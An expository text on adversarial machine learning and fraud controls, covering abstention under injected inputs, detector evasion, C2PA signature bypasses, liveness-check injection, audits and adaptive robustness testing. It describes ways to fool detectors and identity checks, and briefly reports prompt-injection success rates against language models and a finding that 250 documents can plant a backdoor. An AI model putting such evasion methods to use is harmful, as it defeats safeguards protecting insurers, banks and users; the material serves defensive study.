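Goldwasser and colleagues tested abstention on the handwritten letters from their simulated attack, in which an adversary made thousands of near-copies of a few misread images. They used a very simple version of the method. They trained a second model to distinguish the training images from the new batch, and the system abstained on images that this model confidently classified as new. With a suitable threshold, the system rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it kept.

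SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier, was tested for comparison. It rejected 21% of ordinary letters and 24% of images in the adversarial test, where its reported error rate was 77%. The copies made up only half of that test, so the 77% presumably describes the copies alone. Because SelectiveNet judges each image separately, it could not detect that thousands of images were nearly the same.

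The method did much better on a batch that was half lower-case and half capital letters, although it had trained only on lower-case ones. It rejected 46% of the images, nearly all of them capitals, and had an error rate of 0.8%. A method that judges each input separately can therefore cope with unfamiliar inputs if each one looks unusual on its own.

The simple version has no general guarantee. If the second model can only separate training inputs from new ones with a straight line, it can't isolate a dense cluster of new inputs surrounded by training inputs. Rejectron can still reject such a cluster if some rule that fits the training data gives different predictions from h there.

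### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must answer each input as it arrives, unlike an insurer that can collect claims all day and decide them overnight. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs. Before each one, an adversary decides whether to inject an input of its own or let through the next i.i.d. draw from P. The learner predicts or abstains, then sees the true label, but never finds out which inputs were injected. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner. An abstention counts only if the input came from P, so the learner is never penalized for abstaining on injected inputs, however many there are.

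Suppose claims above some unknown amount are fabricated and the rest are genuine. A learner that had to answer could be wrong every time, because the class of thresholds has infinite Littlestone dimension. A cautious learner answers only when every threshold consistent with the past labels gives the same answer. It is never wrong, and it abstains only between the highest amount known to be genuine and the lowest known to be fabricated. A claim from P can land in that gap only if it is closer to the threshold than all earlier claims from P on its side. The probability of this is at most 2/n for the nth claim from P, so the expected number of needless abstentions over 10,000 such claims is at most about 20. Injected claims don't raise this bound, because they can only narrow the gap.

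This much caution is useless against the ring whose range of amounts is unknown. Until the learner sees a fabricated claim, almost any new amount could fall in the range, so it would abstain nearly every time. It does better to risk a mistake when the mistake would teach it a lot. For example, if a new amount lies between two genuine ones, the learner can answer "genuine", and a mistake would show it where the ring's range is.

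Goel and colleagues developed this idea into a method for any class of finite VC dimension, provided the learner knows P. The method measures the remaining uncertainty by ρ_k, the probability that the rules consistent with all labels so far can shatter k fresh draws from P. For each new input, it calculates what ρ_k would become under each label. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave ρ_k larger, so a mistake cuts ρ_k by more than 40%. It starts with k equal to the VC dimension d and moves to the next lower k whenever ρ_k becomes negligible. An input from P rarely leaves both values large, because that would require a substantial ρ_{k+1}, which is already negligible by the time the method uses ρ_k.

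For a VC dimension of d and T inputs, this method makes at most d² ln T mistakes and, on average, at most 6d needless abstentions. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million inputs, these limits are about 1,380 mistakes and 60 abstentions, however many inputs the adversary injects. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) reduced them to about 480 and 2 by combining all the values of k into one measure of uncertainty.

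### When P is unknown

No insurer knows P exactly. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, February 2026) proves that without this knowledge, even when the VC dimension is 1, the total number of mistakes and needless abstentions must grow at least in proportion to √T, where T is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000, whereas a learner that knew P would make at most 48 mistakes and 2 needless abstentions.

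In a version of the proof with 10,000 claims, 100 claims arrive on each of 100 days. Each day's claims come from a new list of 100 garages, exactly one of which is dishonest. The claims on one day, chosen at random, come from P, and the adversary injects the claims on all the other days in the same pattern. Until the dishonest garage turns up, a claim from a new garage has at least a 1% chance of being fabricated, so accepting it adds at least 0.01 mistakes on average. Abstaining adds 0.01 needless abstentions on average, because there is a 1% chance that the day's claims come from P. The learner must do one or the other on a fixed share of the claims, so its total of mistakes and needless abstentions is of the order of 100, which is √T, where T is the number of claims. Each day's list depends on which garage was dishonest the day before, and this keeps the VC dimension at 1.

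The same month, Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension when P is unknown. It covers oblivious adversaries, who fix their injected inputs in advance. The learner can choose any α from 0 to 1/3, and up to constants and logarithms it makes

T^(3α) mistakes and d² T^(1−α) needless abstentions

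A larger α means more mistakes and fewer abstentions. At α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4), so their share of all inputs shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. If the unstated constant is about 1, the limit on abstentions exceeds a million for a VC dimension of 10 and a million inputs. Yu and Blanchard also proved that for any α from 0 to 1, some adversary can force either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions, so no learner can make both very small.

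Blanchard and colleagues closed most of the gap between these limits. Their method makes T^α mistakes and d T^(1−α) needless abstentions, up to constants, and they proved that no method can do better in general. When the two counts are balanced, their total grows as √(dT). They also give exact constants for a slightly weaker version of the method. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million inputs, this version makes at most about 11,000 mistakes and on average no more than 39,000 needless abstentions.

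Yu and Blanchard left open whether similar guarantees against adaptive adversaries are possible for every class of finite VC dimension. Their method covered only classes with additional structure, including linear rules. Blanchard and colleagues improved the limits for those classes but did not settle the general case. The question matters in practice because fraudsters who watch which claims succeed are adaptive. The proofs for oblivious adversaries rely on reordering the inputs from P, which leaves the injected inputs unchanged. An adaptive adversary would have reacted differently to each order.

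All these results also assume that one fixed rule gives the correct label for every input, injected or not, and that the learner sees the label afterwards. Some of the methods still work if the learner gets no label when it abstains, and Blanchard and colleagues' version for this setting uses only the labels that follow mistakes. The insurer, by contrast, learns the truth about claims it sends to investigators but rarely about forgeries it pays.

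### Detectors and the adversaries who know them

Most practical systems use detectors, which look for signs that an adversary has altered an input. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and evaded them all. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know which detector was in use. Each detector relied on a property that its inventors thought all adversarial examples shared, but Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples could be made without these properties.

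*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that is reliable against changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that is reliable up to size ε/2. Many researchers had thought it easier to notice an altered image than to classify it correctly. Suppose someone alters an image by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects the result. The new classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered image for any image that the detector accepts, and copies its label. The search always succeeds because the original, which the detector accepts, lies within that distance. The image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The search could take an impractically long time, but it requires no additional training data.

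This gives a way to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8 steps out of 255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4 steps. The best known classifier trained without extra data achieved about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and twelve implied classifiers far more robust than any known. None of their inventors had claimed such a breakthrough, and later tests broke many of the detectors completely.

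Tramèr's proof concerns limited changes to a real input. It doesn't apply to invented claims, which have no original, or to detectors that examine many inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of new images with a collection of clean ones by measuring how widely the classifier's internal features are spread and how much they change when random noise is added. It then pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times, and raises an alarm if the difference between the original sets is larger than 95% of the differences between reshuffled sets. If the batch is clean and comes from the same distribution as the collection, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

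The table shows how often Zhou and colleagues' detector flagged small photographs from CIFAR-10 whose pixel values had been changed by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The adaptive attack searched for images that the classifier would mislabel and the detector would not flag.

| Batch | Attack | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 images, all altered | Ordinary | 100% |
| 10 images, all altered | Adaptive | 81.8% |
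| 20 images, all altered | Adaptive | 99.8% |
| 50 images, 20 altered | Ordinary | 90.0% |
| 50 images, 10 altered | Ordinary | 35.0% |
| 50 images, none altered | None | 3.8% |

An earlier detector caught only 29% of the batches of 10 in which every image was altered. The new detector is much less reliable when only a small minority of the images are altered. At the insurer's fraud rate of 5%, a batch of 50 claims would contain only two or three forgeries, fewer than in any of these tests. An adversary can also space out fabricated inputs so that each batch contains few of them.

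Measuring only the spread of the features worked better on diluted batches, raising alarms for 78% of those with 10 altered images. But the adaptive attack easily evaded this measure, cutting its alarm rate on fully altered batches of 10 from 100% to 19%.

An alarm shows only that the batch differs from the clean collection, which a hailstorm could also cause. It doesn't identify the altered inputs, so somebody has to examine the whole batch. If the insurer split 10,000 honest claims into batches of 50, a 5% false alarm rate would send about 500 of them for review.

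### What happens to the rejected claims

When a model abstains on an input, someone else has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the insurer's model abstains on 10% of its 9,500 genuine claims and on all 500 fabricated ones. Its investigators have time to check 1,500 claims, so they can just manage the resulting 1,450. If a fraud ring then submits 5,000 crude forgeries and the model abstains on all of them, the queue grows to 6,450 claims, and the investigators can check only 23% of them.

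If the insurer pays the claims that nobody has time to check, about 4,200 forgeries succeed, even though the model accepted none of them. If it refuses them, about 730 honest customers lose their money. If it makes everyone wait, the ring has still disrupted the business. Barreno and colleagues described attacks of this kind, which aim to make a system so troublesome that its operators switch it off. Such attacks are most practical where inputs are easy to produce, as with spam or program files.

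The sequential guarantees exclude this cost because abstaining on an injected input carries no penalty. Kalai and Kanade's approach includes it by penalising every abstention, so its limit rises as adversaries submit more altered inputs. They describe human intervention as a cost to weigh against that of a mistake. For example, if a check costs £100 and always reveals whether a claim is fraudulent, it is worth making when the probability of fraud multiplied by the payout exceeds £100. For a claim of £14,300, the average detected fraud in 2025, a probability of 0.7% is enough. For a claim of £500, the probability must exceed 20%, so a fraudster can avoid most checks by keeping claims small.

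Checks don't always reveal the truth, either, because an investigator who reads only what the claimant submitted may have no better evidence than the model was given.

Abstention also affects some honest people more than others. The limit on needless rejections is an average over P. If people with foreign documents make 2% of genuine claims, a model could abstain on all of those claims and still stay well below a 10% limit. Such groups are especially at risk because the model has seen few examples like theirs. Goldwasser and colleagues say that abstaining can protect under-represented people from wrong decisions but can also harm them, through unequal rejection rates or by withholding correct answers. They cite commercial software that was highly inaccurate at guessing gender from photographs of darker-skinned faces. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine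 learning at all, rather than letting the model abstain. Kalai and Kanade likewise say that abstention does not excuse unrepresentative data.

The insurer can measure each group's rejection rate on held-out genuine claims, but the estimates are imprecise for small groups. With 200 claims from a group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 9.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Adversaries can also widen the differences in rejection rates between groups. If a fraud ring forges invoices from a small garage, a detector that looks for clusters may start to reject claims from the garage's honest customers too. The insurer could set the model to abstain less often for that group, but the ring would then have reason to keep imitating the group's claims.

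## Checking where inputs come from and raising the cost of fabrication

Checking a claim, whether with an investigator or a model, requires evidence that the claimant did not write, some of which can come from a camera, a bank or a company register. An insurer can also make fraud harder and riskier by limiting how often people can submit claims and by auditing claims at random. These controls change the input distribution Q rather than the model, because they restrict which fabricated inputs can arrive and how many an adversary can submit.

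### Signed photographs

The main standard for signed photographs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about a file's history. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash of the image, a number that changes if the image does, and stores it in a record with details such as the time and the device. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature.

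A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular key and that the signed parts of the file have not changed since signing. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that the details in the record can still be false.

Suppose an insurer accepts only photographs signed by the camera, and a policyholder wants to claim for a carpet stain that doesn't exist. Adding the stain with an AI tool would invalidate the signature. But the policyholder can display the edited picture on a television and photograph the screen with a signing camera. The new signature is valid and the record is correct, since that camera did take that picture at that time.

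Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, showed 43 people eight original photographs and eight photographs of a screen, and told them that some were recaptured. The participants classified the photographs correctly 50.15% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues then built a detector that uses a phone's depth sensor to compare the measured distances with those the picture appears to show. It can therefore detect when a picture of a room was taken from a flat screen. The detector was 94.81% accurate on an iPhone, with 0.02% false positives, but only 74.03% accurate on a Samsung phone, with 17.78% false positives. It can't help with a forged contract or invoice, because a genuine one is flat too.

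The policyholder could also pour wine over an offcut of the same carpet and photograph that. The stain is real, the depth is right and nobody has altered the file. Only the claim that an accident ruined the living-room floor is false, and no camera can check that. Sony advertises that its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can confirm that the camera photographed a real subject instead of another picture, but the offcut would pass that test too.

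Signatures have also failed at their narrower task. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-made image, and Nikon suspended the service and promised to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Months after the revocation, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The researchers also replaced the timestamp on one signed photograph and the GPS location on another, both details that would matter to an insurer, and the tools detected neither change. They advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses until its designers fix these faults.

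Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that the owner of an ordinary computer can replace the program that writes the record and get a valid signature on false details. Current phones are easier to secure because they can report whether the expected program is running unmodified.

The insurer also has to decide what to do with unsigned photographs. C2PA states that its design does not protect against someone removing the whole record. If the insurer accepts unsigned photographs, a forger will send one, but refusing them turns away honest customers with older phones. Some signatures also expire. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

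### Live-presence checks and injected video

Banks and other companies that open accounts online often ask applicants to photograph an identity document and then show their face to the camera. A live-presence check is meant to prove that a real person is there, rather than a photograph or a mask. Passive checks analyse the picture, while active ones also ask the person to do something, such as turn their head.

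The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 of these systems and published the results in early 2026. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the department's minimum standard for catching fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Of the seven systems that check identity documents, five accepted too many fraudulent documents and four rejected too many genuine ones, as Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports. The table gives some of the individual results.

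| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine users or documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passive face check (Paravision) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Active face check (Idemia) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Another active face check | 0% | About 6% |
| Document check with the fewest false alarms | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document check with the most false alarms | Over 10% | Over 97% |

At a miss rate of 1.7%, an attacker whose tries are independent has an even chance of succeeding within 41 tries and a 95% chance within 175. The passive check took 2.3 seconds and Idemia's active check took 23, so neither delays an honest user or an attacker much.

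The same programme tested how well software matches a face to a document photo. The median system falsely matched people of similar demographics about 11 times as often as random pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. An error rate measured on random impostors therefore understates the risk from a thief who can choose whose identity to steal.

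An attacker can also bypass the camera, which is called injection. Virtual camera software passes any video to the application as if a lens had captured it, and face-swapping tools can replace the attacker's face with another person's in real time. Slides from NIST distinguish injection from holding a fake up to the lens, and the two fall under different testing standards. Biometric Update reports a testing laboratory's view that checks for fakes held up to the lens are fairly mature and that the industry's main fear in 2026 is injection.

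*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether random gestures expose a live face swap. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks made with two free tools. The checking system asked for movements such as leaning, smiling or covering an eye. It missed 2 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 genuine sessions (11.1%). Overall, gestures made attacks easier to detect. An existing deepfake detector scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session 88% of the time when people sat still, and 99% when it averaged its scores over their gestures.

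When people covered part of their face, the detector became worse at spotting one of the tools, ranking attacks correctly 84% of the time, compared with 91% when they sat still. The tool's setting for keeping hands visible in front of the swapped face may explain this, but Firc and colleagues never ran the tool with that setting off. Attackers typically took 3.6 to 4.0 seconds to complete each gesture, compared with 3.1 for genuine users, though part of the delay came from the software and could shrink on a faster machine.

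Another defence is to detect the virtual camera itself rather than analyse the picture, as *Virtual camera detection* (2025) proposes. Biometric Update reports that a commercial product of this kind blocked every injection and rejected no genuine users in one laboratory test. The laboratory used a fixed list of injection methods, so the result gives little assurance about new methods.

Even a perfect live-presence check proves only that the right living person is at the camera. A fraud ring can still pay someone to open an account in their own name and then hand over the account.

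### Records the user does not control

A forged payslip can fool a lender that relies on payslips. If the lender asks the employer or the tax authority instead, the applicant has to falsify someone else's records, which is usually harder than editing a document. Similarly, if an insurer checks an invoice with the garage, a fraudster needs a garage that will lie for them.

Zurich's UK business compares claims with Companies House (the national company register), the credit agency Equifax and the Insurance Fraud Register. TechRadar reported that this kind of analysis uncovered £17.9 million, or about 16%, of the £109.3 million of fraud the business found in the latest year. Some of that fraud might have been found anyway, and TechRadar did not report how many honest claims the analysis flagged. Records contain mistakes and go out of date. If they conflicted with 3% of the hypothetical insurer's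 9,500 genuine claims, 285 honest customers would have to explain themselves.

Checking a claim against a record proves little if the fraudster chose the claim to match. Anyone can register a company months before it issues its first false invoice, and a stolen identity matches the records because it belongs to a real person. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes a fraud on a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. The thieves obtained photographs of real people, made deepfakes that responded like live faces, and collected $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend requiring people to register in person, which would have been harder to defeat with software.

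### Limits on attempts and answers

The insurer's model misses 8% of fabricated claims, so a fraudster has a 95% chance of getting at least one through in 36 independent tries. If the insurer allows each verified person two claims a year, one person's chance falls to 15% a year. A ring of 18 people can still make 36 tries a year, so the cap depends on how well the insurer can verify that claimants are different people and detect links between them.

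Closing accounts can make repeated attempts expensive. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measures an adversary's cost by the number of accounts that the defender detects before the attack succeeds. If the insurer closes an account whenever its model flags a claim, a fraudster loses 11.5 accounts on average before the first success. If an account in an invented name costs £20, the average loss is £230, far less than a £2,000 payout. If each account needs a real person's verified identity and costs £200, the loss rises to £2,300, more than a single payout. But a fraudster who can reuse the successful forgery pays this cost only once.

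What each answer reveals matters as much as the number of tries allowed. Suppose a lender's pass mark could be any of 1,000 values and an applicant can fake any score. If the lender tells rejected applicants how many points they fell short by, one low application reveals the mark. If it answers only yes or no, the applicant has to keep halving the range, which takes up to 10 applications. If each answer also takes a week, the search can take up to 10 weeks.

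A group can shorten the delay by using extra accounts. If 31 accomplices apply in the same week with evenly spaced scores, they narrow the mark to at most 32 values, and 31 more applications the next week identify it. This takes 62 applications instead of 10, but only two weeks. Delay is therefore a strong defence against one person, but it does little to stop a group unless the lender also limits accounts. Young and colleagues similarly recommend that companies offer AI-image detectors only to known partners, cap the number of queries and withhold confidence scores, because an adversary could use several accounts to get around a cap.

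Some defences try to detect an attacker's search by looking for series of similar queries. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) objects that these defences assume they can link queries to identifiable people who hardly cooperate with each other. *Blacklight* (2020), however, assumes an adversary with many accounts who continues after each ban. Even so, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and Hooda (2023) raised the success rate of attacks against recent query trackers from almost 0% to almost 100% by adapting the attacks to the trackers' rejections.

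None of these limits affects an adversary who prepares offline with a substitute model and submits only the finished file. They also inconvenience honest people. A family with a burst pipe, a stolen bicycle and storm damage in one year would exceed a cap of two claims, and a customer who receives a refusal with no explanation can't correct a mistake in the file.

### Random audits

Deterrence depends on what a fraudster expects to gain. Suppose a false claim earns £2,000 if nobody audits it and costs a penalty of £10,000 if somebody does, and that audits always detect fraud. With a share a of claims audited, the average profit is

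(1 − a) × £2,000 − a × £10,000 = £2,000 − £12,000a

This reaches zero when a is one in six, so above that rate fraud loses money on average. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves a general version. Faking stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the difference in payoff between being accepted and being caught, at least equals the advantage of faking over the best honest alternative. Here the difference is £12,000 and the advantage is £2,000.

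The break-even audit rate is sensitive to the assumptions. If audits detect only half of the fraud they examine, the insurer has to audit one claim in three. If instead the false claim is worth £14,300, the average detected fraud in 2025, the break-even rate is 59%. Penalties also work badly on people who can't pay them. If a fraud ring files its claims through recruits from whom the insurer can recover only £500, the insurer has to audit 80% of claims.

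Auditing one in six of 10,000 claims takes 1,667 audits, but the insurer's investigators have time for only 1,500. If audits wrongly accuse 2% of the honest people they examine, about 32 genuine claimants will face a £10,000 penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, in their model, audits beyond the level that deters fraud only add to this harm. They find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer a few audits with severe penalties, although more audits with milder penalties would be better for everyone together.

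Audits deter fraud best if fraudsters can't find claims that the insurer never audits. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that giving every suspicious report the same chance of an audit best encourages truthfulness when acceptance depends on a known threshold and the audit budget is fixed. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that audits can also make the model more accurate, because a lender that deters faking can again use features it would otherwise have to discount.

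Random audits also measure the model's error on current inputs. The insurer waits until a batch of claims is complete, draws a random sample and has investigators establish the truth. Because the claims are fixed before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality applies. After 1,667 audits, the measured error is within 3.3 percentage points of the model's true error on the batch, with 95% confidence.

When the insurer paid 500 copies of one forgery, it recorded them as genuine, so its own records did not show the mistake. Auditing a random sample of 1,667 claims would cover about 83 of the copies, enough to expose the forgery and correct their labels. But if the audits detect only half of all forgeries, the insurer will count only about half of the forgeries it missed.

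Insurers prefer to audit large or suspicious claims, which would bias a simple average of the audited claims. They can correct for this by weighting each audited claim by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a claim with a 1-in-50 chance counts as 50. This works only if every claim, including the small ones, has some chance of an audit.

### Can controls replace robust models?

Raff and colleagues argue that for most companies they can. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company gives up by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes errors at the same rate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

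z < A × p

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, a robust version must lose less than 0.95 points of accuracy to be worth using. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points. If controls then cut attacks from 1% of inputs to 0.1%, it falls to 0.94 points. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend first reducing p, the share of inputs that are attacks, by restricting who can use the model, retraining often enough that old attacks stop working, and auditing random predictions to put an upper bound on p. Retraining helps only if the new labels are correct.

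A review of eight reported attacks concluded that other controls could have largely prevented most of them. The sample was small and predates the widespread use of generative AI. The review also rated poisoning as unrealistic, but the later finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor has weakened that judgement for models trained on public web text.

Cheap generative tools raise p, because anyone can now make the photographs and invoices for a false claim. They have less effect on controls that don't depend on the quality of the forgery, such as audits. If supporting evidence used to cost a fraudster £500, auditing one claim in eight was enough to deter a £2,000 fraud. If the evidence now costs nothing, the insurer needs to audit one in six. The tools weaken live-presence checks more because, according to Firc and colleagues, a single public photograph and an ordinary graphics card are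 enough for a live face swap.

Organised groups weaken the argument more, because they can divide their attempts among many people, share the answers, register companies and recruit members who have little to lose from a penalty. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and other financial institutions, where the rewards justify persistent attacks, and a large insurer surely belongs with them. But robust training would do little about invented claims, so the insurer has to rely mainly on outside records and audits.

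Caps and audits can't limit an attacker's private tests of a malware scanner, because antivirus companies sell their scanners to home users. Researchers worked out how the antivirus product Cylance recognised harmless programs, then copied the relevant text into malicious files, which Cylance then accepted. Raff and colleagues concede that robust machine learning was one of the only workable defences in that case.

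## Testing a system against adversaries who adapt

A company that relies on a model or a detector needs to know how well it will work after adversaries have studied it. Developers often test a defence on attacks that people have used before. This measures how well the defence handles those attacks, but adversaries can use others.

### Why known attacks are another held-out test

Suppose the insurer buys software that detects AI-made photographs. It tries the software on 1,000 such photographs from past claims, and the software catches them all. By the 3/n rule, the miss rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for photographs drawn from P, the distribution that supplied the past ones. If the software works by finding a faint pattern that image generators leave, and forgers learn to remove the pattern, the miss rate on new claims could rise to nearly 100%.

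A fixed collection of attacks also tends to make new defences look stronger than they are. People usually collect attacks that were tuned to beat earlier systems. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that such attacks may work badly against a new defence simply because it is different. Developers make this problem worse if they also use the collection to build the defence.

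Running more random tests doesn't help much, because a guided search can find errors that random tests almost never reveal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that testing one fixed alteration against one fixed defence can't support claims about attackers who know the defence or can keep trying.

### Stating what the adversary can do

A sound test starts with a description of the adversary's goal, knowledge, options and budget. The insurer might assume that a fraudster wants payment for one invented claim of £2,000, knows how the model works, can submit any documents a claims handler would believe, and can file 36 claims. The insurer can then make a prediction that an experiment could refute, such as that fewer than 5% of these fraudsters will succeed.

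Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows everything about how the defence works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. A defender can still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The insurer's random selection of claims to audit meets both conditions, because the insurer makes a new selection each time. A lender's fixed pass mark fails the second, because applicants can find it by trying different scores.

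The attacker's budget includes both claims and computation. The insurer can limit how many claims a person files, but not how long a fraudster's computer runs at home. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a test shouldn't artificially restrict the attacker's computation. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the defence more robust.

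### Designing an attack for the defence

An attack that worked on one defence can fail on another that is no more secure. Suppose an image classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that uses the gradient to search for misclassified images then has no direction to follow, even though those images still exist.

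Athalye and colleagues called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and showed how to get around it. Their attack applies the rounding normally when computing the classifier's answer. When computing the gradient, it treats the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, or replaces it with a smooth approximation. The resulting gradients are slightly inaccurate, but following them over many iterations still leads to inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

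Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had kept 80% accuracy under attack in its inventors' tests, but the new attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to fool.

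Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors thought it would be computationally impossible for an attack to account for all the random choices. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Testers can often tell when a search has failed. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so an outsider's attack should never do better. In the original tests of the pixel encoding, images made to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the 80% under direct attack. A guided search has also failed if random changes find errors that it missed, or if it still can't fool the model on some images when allowed to change them without limit.

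By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defeated all 13 defences they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using only known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an older defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Others had searched for inputs by optimising a quantity that didn't correspond to a successful attack, so even a perfect search could have missed an input that caused an error.

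Tramèr and colleagues found that simpler attacks usually worked better, because testers could see why an attack failed and correct it. No single attack would have beaten all 13 defences.

A well-designed attack can also show that a defence is better than sceptics expect. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One failed when the attack accounted for the compression. Those that produced the most realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy, which suggests that their robustness did not come only from hiding gradients.

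### Raising the budget and reporting success

Testers then increase the budget until the success rate levels off. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first search stopped too soon. Suppose the insurer hires people to attack its model, and 20% of them succeed within 10 tries, 32% within 20, 38% within 40 and 39% within 80. They have probably exhausted their current approach, although a different one might raise the success rate further.

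Testers should use several different attacks and count an input as vulnerable if any of them works. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images. If they succeed on different halves, the model's accuracy under attack is zero, although testers who used only one of the attacks would measure 50%.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports success rates for prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or document makes a language model act against its user. Against GPT 5.6 Sol, 3.1% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 20.0% succeeded within 15 attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts.

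If each attempt on GPT 5.6 Sol had independently had a 3.1% chance of success, about 38% of attacks would have succeeded within 15 attempts. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that some test situations were much harder than others, so repeated attempts added less. Testers therefore need to measure the success rate at each number of attempts, because they can't reliably calculate it from the rate for the first attempt.

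The result must also include the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything stops every attack. Suppose the insurer's detector flagged 0.63% of genuine claims when the attackers' success rate was 39%. A stricter threshold might cut their success rate to 10% but flag 6% of genuine claims, or 570 of the 9,500. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every threshold, and Carlini and colleagues recommend one for any system that can abstain.

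### AutoAttack as a minimum standard

Designing an attack for each defence takes skill, and a defence's inventors have little incentive to do it well. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks on image classifiers with no settings to adjust. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds.

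Two of the attacks are improved gradient searches. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and return to the best point found so far. One search uses the ordinary loss, which can become almost flat when a classifier is extremely confident. If the probability of the correct label is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by 1,000 could therefore make this search fail without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

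The other search avoids the problem by maximising a ratio of score differences:

−(z_y − z_o) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_o is the highest score of any other label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio becomes positive when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a version of this ratio that targets particular wrong labels.

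The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth uses only the classifier's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image, so it can work where gradients are useless.

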